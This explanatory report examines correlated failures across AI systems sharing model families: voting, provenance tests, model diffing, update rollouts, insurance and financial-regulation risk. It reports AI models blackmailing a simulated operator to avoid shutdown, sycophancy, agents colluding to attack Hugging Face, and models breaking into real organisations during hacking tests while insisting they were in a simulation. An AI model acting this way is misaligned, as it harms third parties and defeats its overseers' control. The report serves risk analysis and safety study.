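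Real systems also gain much less than perfect routing would allow. In the mathematics test, a perfect router could have gained 11 percentage points over the best model, but it would have had to know in advance which model would be right. Chen built four routers for a smaller pool of 15 models, in which perfect routing would have gained about four points. The best router scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could easily be chance. Two others did worse than the best single model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, was given a summary of each model's strengths and sent every question to the same model. It is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which of several strong models will answer it correctly.

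### When weaker models outvote a stronger one

Voting can also make a system worse than its best member. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are completely independent. A majority is right only if at least two of the three are right:

(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.792

The vote is right 79% of the time, so the company would do better to use the strong model alone. A vote among three independent models that are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. Adding independent models therefore doesn't help if they are much weaker.

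Chen found the same problem in practice. Across all 455 ways of choosing three models from a pool of 15, a simple majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three models on hard questions, and two points less accurate on easier ones. The weaker models often made different mistakes from the strong one, but mainly this led them to outvote it when it was right.

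The results changed when Chen compared models of similar quality. The errors of a mixed group of models, with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best single model. With three answers each, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average and was ahead in all 60 random divisions of the data. On the mathematics test, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Combining different models seems to add some reliability if they are about equally good, but the gain is small.

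Chen's pool did not include systems that check and act on documents, where a vote can work differently. Tunctürk and colleagues tested a vote among the three models that read off the warnings in their chemical-hazard system. Across about 90 runs each, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed seven times and a small Qwen model failed 30 times, while the majority vote failed once. The vote would have greatly reduced failures for a company that had chosen the Qwen model, but it would not have helped one that had chosen GPT-5-mini. The runs covered only nine chemicals, so they can't show which arrangement would be better over a wider range.

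That system voted on each hazard warning separately, so it can exceed Chen's ceiling. If each of the three models omits a different warning, all three answers are wrong, but every warning still gets at least two votes and the combined list is correct. A company can use this method when an answer has parts it can check one by one, such as the clauses in a contract or the items on an invoice. The method doesn't help when the answer is a single number or a yes-or-no decision.

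The program that counts the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if it failed on 5% of cases, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model, Gemini. Adding more models would not help, because all their answers would pass through the same program.

### Different models reading the same bad evidence

In every vote described so far, all the models had the same information, which may be wrong. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the effect for nine agents that vote yes or no. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 1.96% of the time. If misleading evidence raises each agent's error rate to 80% in one case out of ten, the majority is wrong 11.57% of the time.

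Krishnamaneni and Kurni also looked at where to use a more accurate checker that can examine only about a quarter of the cases. Checking close votes works best in this example. But if the misleading evidence is strong enough to make each agent wrong 90% of the time, unanimous votes are wrong in 24% of cases. Checking close votes then leaves 9.98% of final decisions wrong, which is worse than the 9.41% left by checking at random. Checking the cases where it helps most, starting with the unanimous ones, leaves 6.73% wrong. They calculated these figures exactly from assumed error rates and did not test real agents.

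The remedy for bad evidence is to give the agents different sources. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deleting a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while the network records and the database's status report show active users. Three reviewers who all read the monitoring report will probably approve the deletion. If each reads a different source, two of them have good reason to refuse.

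He and Yu ran a computer simulation of this kind of decision with one corrupt source of evidence. The table shows how often the simulated reviewers approved an unsafe action.

| Simulated reviewers | Unsafe approvals when two of three must agree | Unsafe approvals when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
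| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Separate evidence made an enormous difference in He and Yu's simulation, but different model names made almost none. The simulation used no language models, and each simulated reviewer that received the corrupt evidence approved the action with a probability that He and Yu had set beforehand. They deliberately left out faults that affect a whole model family, which are the faults that using different models is supposed to protect against. The simulation therefore can't show that different models are useless, only that they are a poor defence against a corrupt source that every reviewer reads.

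Separate evidence could also help an organisation notice that one of its sources is wrong. In the simulation, with a vote of two out of three, reviewers who used the same model disagreed in 91% of cases when they read different sources, compared with 26% when they all read the same one. The organisation could ask a person to look into such disagreements. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for repeating the comparison with real models, but they report no results yet.

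## Whether treating systems as a group finds and fixes faults sooner

Using a mix of models protects against undiscovered faults. Supporters of oversight by group would rather find a fault once, trace every system that has it and repair them together. This saves time only if inspectors can tell which systems are related, learn something by comparing them, and get a repair to all of them.

### Working out which systems are related

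The easiest way to establish lineage is to read what the vendor has published, such as the model's description, licence and the configuration file that comes with the weights. But many developers do not name a base model. In the supply-chain study mentioned earlier, developers named a parent for only 22% of the vulnerable models. Configuration files can also be misleading. Kimi K2.5's, for example, lists DeepSeek V3's architecture.

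An inspector who has both models' weights can do much better. Training starts from random numbers, so two networks trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design and data. Further training of an existing model usually changes its weights only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in a statistical test, which identified every related pair among the 210 pairs of 21 open models. But someone who buys a hosted product usually can't get its weights and has to work from the text it produces.

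Text written by chatbots is recognisable. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per chatbot and tested it on the rest. The classifier picked the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still right 88.9% of the time after the team removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so word choice provides much of the evidence.

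However, a method that can recognise a chatbot can't necessarily recognise its relatives. The same method distinguished a Qwen base model from its own instruction-trained version with 96.8% accuracy, despite their direct relationship. Accuracy fell to 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen2.5, which have different weights. The classifier can also only choose among the models in its training data, so it would assign an unfamiliar product to one of them. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on another model's text can pick up its traits, so the classifier might mistake Inkling for Kimi.

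Newer tests check directly whether one model descends from another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models remembering examples from late in their training better than early ones. If a suspect model also remembers a developer's late examples better, it probably descends from that training run. Developers shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should not show this pattern. The test gave very strong evidence of descent for all but six of more than 40 derivatives of the Pythia and OLMo models. But it requires a record of the order in which the developer used its data, which most developers keep private.

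*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only ordinary text from the suspect model, along with the source model's scores for possible next tokens. Anyone with enough computing power can calculate those scores for an open model such as K3. The test assumes that the vendor has not altered its product to evade detection. This assumption is reasonable for a vendor that merely left its base model out of an announcement, but not for one determined to hide it.

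The result also depends on which models count as related. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if it is a base model with further training or less precisely stored weights, and as unrelated if it was trained from scratch. Inkling is unrelated to Kimi by that definition, so a negative result does not rule out habits learned from another model's text.

Checking one product against many possible ancestors creates false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly matches unrelated models 5% of the time, and an inspector compares a product with 161 base models, the number in the supply-chain study described earlier. If one of them is the true parent, the inspector should still expect about eight false matches among the other 160. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method that returns a set of candidates containing all the true relatives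 with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The inspector then knows how often the method may miss a relative, but may still have to rule out some unrelated candidates.

### What comparing related models can reveal

Model diffing means looking for differences between two models' behaviour or internal activity. Comparing behaviour reveals only differences that appear on the prompts an inspector thought to try, but comparing internal activity can give clues about other prompts to try.

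In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model before and after narrow training. They gave both versions the same unrelated text and measured the difference in their internal activity over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the trained model's activity, it wrote text that resembled its training data. An AI investigator with access to these results identified the subject of the training much more successfully than one that could only question the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training largely removed the traces, so the method may work less well on commercial products, which vendors often train on broader data.

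Comparing models can also suggest how to repair them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after training that caused emergent misalignment. They found an internal pattern, which they called a toxic persona, that strongly influenced the misaligned behaviour. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign it.

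Two models with different architectures have no matching parts to subtract. A crosscoder, a tool that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by learning a single list of features from both models as they read the same text:

activity in model A ≈ f₁ × a₁ + f₂ × a₂ + f₃ × a₃ + …

activity in model B ≈ f₁ × b₁ + f₂ × b₂ + f₃ × b₃ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature at a given point in the text, and a₁ and b₁ are the patterns it produces in models A and B. If b₁ is close to zero, only model A uses the feature. In separate work in 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that the usual way of training crosscoders can mislabel a shared feature as belonging to only one model.

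In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied an improved version of the method to unrelated models. They found a feature for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS that makes it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. They also found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a small Qwen model and in a DeepSeek model built on a Qwen base. Comparing only the Qwen and DeepSeek models might have hidden these last features, because a feature that both models use in the same way does not show up as a difference.

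The same problem affects comparisons of behaviour. Suppose an inspector without an answer key asks three models built on the same base 1,000 questions about drug doses. All three inherited the same wrong answers to 30 questions, and each gets another 20 wrong that the others get right. If the inspector investigates every disagreement, the comparison exposes all 60 mistakes unique to one model but none of the 30 shared ones. An unrelated model would expose those 30 if it answered them correctly, but it might have learned the same errors elsewhere. A reliable answer key would expose them without comparing models.

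### When rivals test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but also made more mistakes. Someone who had tested only Claude models might have thought that so many refusals were normal.

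The two companies' models also had faults in common. Anthropic reported that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, such as flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. All the models sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down. Comparing one company's models with the other's would not have exposed these shared faults. Anthropic found them because it had designed its tests to treat the behaviour as bad, so a developer may gain more from a rival's tests than from comparing its models with the rival's.

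### Faults and repairs that spread together

OpenAI had already dealt with a serious case of sycophancy that spring. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model then began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, but they seemed to like it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

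OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. By the next day it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Because everyone used the same model, the fault could reach a huge audience in days, but OpenAI could also restore the old version quickly, without any user having to do anything.

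That repair was quick because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself. A repair to a model's weights doesn't automatically reach derivatives that may have inherited the fault. If Moonshot corrected a fault in K3's weights, it could update its own chat service, but Harvey would have to adapt Tenet to the new weights, and Tenet's original training took two months. Cognition would also have to adapt SWE-2.

A fault can spread faster than its repair even when a single company has direct access to every system. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines by then. Mac and Linux computers did not crash. Many of the Windows machines crashed before they could receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike said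 that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were working again by 25 July.

A staged release reduces this risk by keeping most machines on the old version for a while. If CrowdStrike had first updated a random 1% of the machines that crashed, the faulty update could have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Staging wouldn't have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the first users liked it. Staging also slows repairs if a company releases those in stages too.

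Repairs to Waymo's driverless taxis show how much of the work happens before a company sends out new software. The table gives dates from Waymo's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, beginning with *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* on school buses.

| Fault | Earlier events | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 | New software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 |
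| Entering flooded, higher-speed roads | Restrictions on all affected cars by 20 April 2026 | Permanent repair still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
| Driving in freeway construction zones | Restrictions on freeway driving, then a decision on 8 June 2026 to recall | New software from 16 June; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |

In the school-bus case, the software release ended 53 days after the first citation, but it took just 12 of those days. Most of the delay came from finding, building and testing a repair, which a common design doesn't necessarily speed up. The citations continued until after the release began, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

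The flooding recall covered 3,791 cars across the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), so the newer cars had the fault too. But because Waymo controls all the cars, it could change their maps and restrict where they drove in bad weather. NHTSA confirmed that every affected car had those changes by 20 April, four days before Waymo decided on a recall. Grouping the cars let Waymo contain the danger quickly, even though nobody yet knew how to remove it.

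Waymo's problems with construction zones continued after the freeway repair in June. In November, Fortune reported that several cars had entered a construction closure and that California had barred Waymo from its freeways on the 11th. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026, but continued to serve city streets. Later that month, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two recalls on the same day, including one for which there was still no fix. Because so many cars use the same system, one unresolved fault can shut down part of a service everywhere.

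Sometimes recognising a fault takes longer than fixing it. Educated Guesswork's *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You* describes how dozens of Waymo cars made three-point turns in a San Francisco woman's driveway, many times a day. The turns continued for weeks after she complained and stopped soon after a local television crew filmed them. Waymo replied that the cars were obeying the rules of the road. One car turning there would have been a minor nuisance, so a company that judged each turn separately could easily miss the problem they caused together.

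A larger failure in July 2026 also went unnoticed at first. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents that were supposed to work alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had made contact with each other, and that about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

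Most of the activity in the attack came from one internal model, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Near-impossible tasks were therefore a shared cause that grouping by lineage would have missed.

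The agents' common origin helped OpenAI contain them but did not lead it to find the problem sooner. One of its teams noticed agents contacting each other in late May, but the people who led the security response in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents began the main attack. The company later quarantined the main model's weights, which dealt with all the agents based on that model in a single step.

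### One evaluator for four developers

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside evaluator. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed led to the break-ins.

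Other developers had used the same evaluator. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website because the site's address matched the name of Irregular's fictional target. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for a break-in by one of its models, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reported that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems in a May test. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* called Irregular "one weak point" and counted three developers, but Google brings the total to four.

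Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the later disclosures all concern the same underlying issue, so an outside inspector was a common cause of failures at four developers. But Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different one. If Anthropic is right, disabling only the scenario with the badly chosen company name would not have solved the problem.

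Sharing an evaluator helped spread the warning. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular told the press that it had notified all the developers concerned by the end of the month. If each developer had built its own faulty test, each might have had to discover the mistake separately. But nobody noticed the mistake for months, even though four developers were using the same evaluator, and one of them looked only because of an unrelated attack. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, dating from January, that also occurred in one of Irregular's tests.

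The evaluator's mistake made the break-ins possible, but the models also contributed. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5, for instance, kept insisting it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

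Anthropic then compared Mythos 5 with two newer relatives in a simulation of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The comparison usefully identified Mythos 5 as an outlier, although a 30% rate is also alarming. But it came too late to prevent the incident, because Anthropic's pre-release tests had not included a similar situation.

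Using several evaluators would limit how many developers one mistake could affect, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online 19 times in 122 runs, according to Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system*. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but, OpenAI notes, had not told them clearly how they could use it. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

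A developer can protect itself more directly by checking before each test whether the machines can reach the internet. Anthropic says that such a check, along with live monitoring, could have exposed Irregular's mistake sooner. Developers could also compare records, as long as they don't all rely on the same investigator. METR examined OpenAI's incident and has agreed to examine Anthropic's. In the OpenAI case, its staff had so many records to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. If those agents tend to miss the same kind of evidence, both investigations could miss it.

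## Choosing how many model families to deploy, and where

An organisation that deploys AI has to decide now how many model families to use, which services to run on each, and how much to spend on preparing for a failure, even though researchers haven't settled how often models fail together.

Suppose an organisation runs 100 services, such as answering customers and checking invoices. It can run them all on one model family, or 25 on each of four. Each family has a 5% chance per year of a flaw that disables every service using it, and flaws occur independently across families. The organisation loses five services a year on average under either arrangement, because 5% × 100 and 4 × 5% × 25 both equal 5.

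The two arrangements differ in how the losses arrive. With one family, the organisation loses nothing in 95% of years and everything in the other 5%. With four, the chance of losing at least 25 services is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

but the chance of losing at least 50 is only 1.4%, and the chance of losing all 100 is about 1 in 160,000.

If each lost service does the same harm, choosing between one family and four makes no difference to the average harm. The choice often matters, though, because an organisation can cope with a small loss. Suppose staff can do the work of any 30 services by hand. With one family, a failure leaves 70 services uncovered, an average of 3.5 a year. With four, staff can cover the loss of any one family, and the average falls to 0.29. Four families are worthwhile if their extra yearly cost is less than the harm from about 3.2 uncovered services. One family is better if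 the main cost is a fixed amount per failure, such as an investigation, because four families have four times as many failures in total.

### When one family is safer, and when four are

In the second row of the table, the organisation concentrates its scrutiny on one family, which cuts that family's risk from 5% to 2%. In the last row, each family's total risk stays at 5%, but 1 percentage point of it comes from a common cause that disables all four.

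| Arrangement | Average services lost | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing half or more | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family | 5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One family, closely scrutinised | 2 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Four independent families | 5 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |
| Four families with a common cause | 5 | 16.1% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Closer scrutiny makes one family better on average and disruption much rarer, but four families are still the better choice if the organisation mainly fears losing everything. In the example with staff who can cover 30 services, scrutiny would have to cut the single family's risk to about 0.4% to match four independent ones. The 2% figure is only an assumption, and a customer may struggle to reduce the risk that far because it can test a model on its own work but usually can't inspect the developer's training.

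The common cause makes a total loss about 1,600 times as likely as it is with four independent families, but only a fifth as likely as with one ordinary family. The common cause also makes extra families much less useful. The chance of a total loss would be 1.16% with two families, 1.01% with three and 1.00% with four, so an organisation that mainly wants to avoid a total loss gets most of the benefit from the second family.

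The result reverses when an attacker needs to compromise only one family to do the full damage. Suppose all 100 services can read the same customer database, and the yearly 5% is the chance that an attacker takes control of a given family's agents. The chance that the database leaks is then 5% with one family and 18.5% with four, so one family is clearly better, especially if scrutiny cuts its risk to 2%. But if each family's services can read only a quarter of the records, a break-in exposes only that quarter, and four families again make losses more frequent but smaller.

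### Which services to put on which family

Which services run on which family matters as much as the number of families. Suppose the 100 services form 25 workflows of four steps each, and a workflow stops if any step fails. If the organisation puts each step on a different family, every workflow has an 18.5% chance of stopping. If it keeps each workflow on one family and divides the workflows among the four families, the chance for each is 5%. Services that can replace each other are better placed on different families. For example, if a bank runs its phone and chat help on different families, customers can still use one when the other fails.

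Splitting services between families also differs from backing them up. In the original split, a failure still stops 25 services, because none of them has a second model ready. If every service instead runs on one family and can switch to another, it stops only when both fail:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

The organisation then loses an average of 0.25 services a year instead of five, if the switch always works. The average rises to 1.2 if the switch works 80% of the time, and to 2.6 if it works half the time. With the 1% common cause included, the average is 1.16 even if the switch always works.

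Backups cost more than splitting because the organisation must adapt and test each service on two models. It could limit the cost by backing up only the services that matter most. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that firms rated 16% of their AI uses as highly material. At that rate, an organisation with 100 services would need 16 backups.

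A backup model helps only after somebody notices the failure, so it protects well against an outage but poorly against a backdoor or plausible wrong advice. A second model that checks or votes on each answer may catch some of those errors, but the organisation must pay to run both models all the time. A backup that permanently holds passwords and access to data also gives an attacker another way in.

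### How concentrated the market is

The 2024 survey asked 118 firms to list their top three outside providers of AI models. The three most common names made up 44% of all those listed, up from 18% in 2022. This result is widely repeated as a claim that three suppliers account for 44% of AI models in British finance, but it measures how often firms named a supplier, so a supplier whose model runs one small service counts as much as one whose model runs fifty.

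The Bank and the FCA published a new survey in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest providers of access to models accounted for 54% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest cloud and computing providers for 79%. Firms described many of the cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. Ten firms had 62% of the AI systems rated highly material, so the choices of a few large institutions could matter more than the market average.

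The rise from 44% to 54% is an imperfect measure of growing concentration. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 of the 196 firms. The figures also can't be used to tell when different vendors use the same base model.

Such hidden links could greatly change the 100-service comparison. Suppose the organisation thinks it has four families, but two of its vendors have built on Kimi K3, as Harvey and Cognition did. A disabling flaw in K3 would stop 50 services. The chance of losing at least half the services would be 5.2%, compared with 1.4% for four independent families. That is slightly higher than if the organisation had used one family for everything.

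### Losses that hit many clients at once

Insurers have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 5% yearly chance of an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about five claims a year, and more than 12 about once in 700 years. If all the clients depend on one model family and fail together, the insurer gets no claims in 19 years out of 20 and 100 claims in the other. A reserve for 12 claims would be generous if failures were independent, but it would leave 88 claims uncovered if the shared model family failed.

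Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen examined this problem in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains their distinction between concentration risk, where many organisations depend on one supplier, and correlation risk, where separate systems make similar mistakes without a shared outage. Correlation risk may be hard to notice. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) reports that the connection may emerge only gradually, through claims, complaints and lawsuits against seemingly unrelated organisations.

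The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives, and did not estimate how often such failures happen or what they cost. Their findings are therefore informed opinion, mostly from people at one insurer. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* summarises the report as saying that using several AI suppliers gives a false sense of security. That is a fair warning against relying on the number of suppliers, but diversity can still help. Even with the 1% common cause, using four families reduced the chance of total loss from 5% to 1%.

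The reinsurer Swiss Re also warned in a September report that one outage could produce claims from otherwise unrelated clients and under several types of policy, according to cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at St. Gallen, argues that insurers can cover some AI errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures across many organisations are much harder to insure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that he recommends narrow cover and conservative limits on payouts.

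The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, according to Mreža's *Umjetna inteligencija je preskupa za osiguranje*. Willis' *Leaders must move from caution to control* (2026) reports that some insurers still use policies that don't mention AI, while others sell explicit AI cover and ask more about a client's controls. A business could easily assume that an older policy covers an AI failure and learn otherwise only when it makes a claim.

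So far, these fears are mostly about future losses. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), Allianz Commercial knows of AI-related cases that could cost the industry about $100 million in total, but AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss in its claims data. Allianz adds that insurers may record some AI losses under other headings, such as cyber or product liability.

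### What financial regulators ask for

Financial regulators care about failures across a whole market, which no firm can prevent alone. Suppose four banks each run 100 services. If each bank uses a different model family, a flaw in one family disables one bank and leaves three that might serve its customers. If each bank splits its services equally among the same four families, the same flaw disables a quarter of every bank's services. The market loses 100 services either way. Splitting protects each bank from losing all its services, but it leaves no unaffected bank to help the others.

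A working group of the AI Consortium, which brings together the Bank, the FCA and outside experts, has looked at how AI could spread problems between firms. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a concern that shared technical dependencies could create common points of failure. According to The Legal 500, the FCA wants firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, and has confirmed that its major-incident reporting rules will extend to serious AI failures and near-misses. Such reports could help the FCA spot a fault that several firms share before any of them recognises the pattern. Neither regulator has told firms how many model families to use.

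In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue more forcefully for limiting dependence on any one model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own. They model a fleet of AI agents that share a base model, and they measure its risk by expected shortfall, which banks use for the average loss in the worst cases. They prove that, under their assumptions, the shared model sets a minimum expected shortfall that adding agents can't reduce.

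In the 100-service example, the organisation loses all 100 services in the worst 5% of years if it uses one family. It loses an average of 32 with four independent families, and 45 with four that share the 1% common cause. Adding more families would reduce the average of 45, but never below 20, because the common cause alone contributes 1% × 100 ÷ 5% = 20.

Nagaraj and Lee also simulated fleets and the diversification benefit lost in a monoculture. Their inputs are illustrative, and they describe matching them to real systems as an unsolved problem. The simulations show how a shared base model could matter, but not how much capital a bank should hold against it. Their conclusion that monitoring can't replace prevention depends on the assumption that a reviewer can't stop an irreversible action in time, which is less realistic at a bank that makes every large payment wait an hour for approval.

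Their theory also explains why the risk of attack may not stay at 5%. A popular model is a more attractive target, as Windows is. A firm that reduces its dependence on that model also makes attacks on other firms less rewarding or less likely to spread, but it pays the whole cost itself. Without regulation, firms may therefore do too little to reduce their dependence.

### Updates, fallbacks and records

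An organisation can reduce its exposure without adding a family to every service. Each measure deals with a different part of the problem.

| Measure | Protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged updates | New faults that appear soon after a change | Repairs reach some services later |
| Tested fallbacks | Long interruptions after a failure has come to light | Regular drills, and staff or software kept ready |
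| Records of underlying models | Hidden dependence, and slow searches for affected services | Staff time, and negotiation with reluctant vendors |
| Modular design | Slow and expensive switching | Building a connecting layer that can itself fail |
| Separate data and access | A break-in that spreads to other services | Less convenient sharing between services |

Staged updates are probably the cheapest protection for an organisation that stays with one family. Suppose it runs 100 services and has a 5% chance each year of losing them all, with 3 points of that risk coming from faulty updates and 2 from flaws already in the model. It now installs each update on five services first and waits a fortnight before updating the rest, which exposes two-thirds of the faulty updates. The chance of losing all 100 services falls to about 3%, with a 2% chance of losing only the first five. The average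 loss falls from 5 services a year to 3.1. This works only if the vendor lets customers choose when to change versions and keeps the old version available.

Waiting is riskier when the update fixes a security hole. Teleborsa notes that AI is helping people find software vulnerabilities faster, which pushes many organisations to update the same systems at the same time. An organisation could shorten the wait for urgent fixes and keep the full fortnight for new features. It should also test the whole service after an update, since members of the AI Consortium note that the models within a system can change independently.

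Allianz has a separate category, "AI-dependency losses", for losses that grow because a company has no workable fallback, whether or not AI caused the initial event. A power cut that stops an AI claims processor for a day may cost little if staff still know how to handle claims, and much more if nobody does. TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk* recommends considering backup models as well as fixed rules or manual work. The advice is sensible, though it comes from an executive at Fusion Risk Management, a company in the resilience business.

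Whatever the fallback, the organisation needs to rehearse it with real work at realistic volumes. A backup model can be available and still fail because it formats an answer differently or lacks permission to open a file. Staff can also lose the skills to take over if they never practise.

The other measures depend on the organisation keeping a record of each service's vendor, base model, version and host, and of what the service can read or change. The insurer AXA XL recommends an inventory of where AI is used and which data and actions it can reach, according to Professional Security's *AI round-up*. Adding base models to that inventory would reveal that two vendors both depend on K3. Vendors may not want to disclose their base models, so the buyer should ask for this information, and for notice of any change, before signing. Lewis Silkin reports that firms are already paying more attention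 to audit rights, transparency and model updates when they negotiate.

How quickly an organisation can act on its records depends on how hard it is to switch models. DoorDash estimates that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months, and a known flaw could remain in use for that long. In material on AI for cyber defence, the Bank and the FCA suggest a modular design, in which a layer of software separates the tools from any particular model. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* explains that this can make it easier to compare and replace models and vendors. But if all four families in the example depend on the same layer, a 1% yearly risk of it failing is a common cause of failure that limits the value of having four.

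### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

An organisation also has to choose how many agents to run, separately from how many model families to use. A hundred agents from one family still share its flaws, and they can interfere with each other even when the model has no flaws.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five models in 77 simulated scenarios where users had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table shows how close two Claude models came to the best possible result when the agents in a team could message each other.

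| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

The coordinator also did better with shared meals and trips, honouring a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. In the clinic, the size of its advantage varied with the model and how the patients' information arrived.

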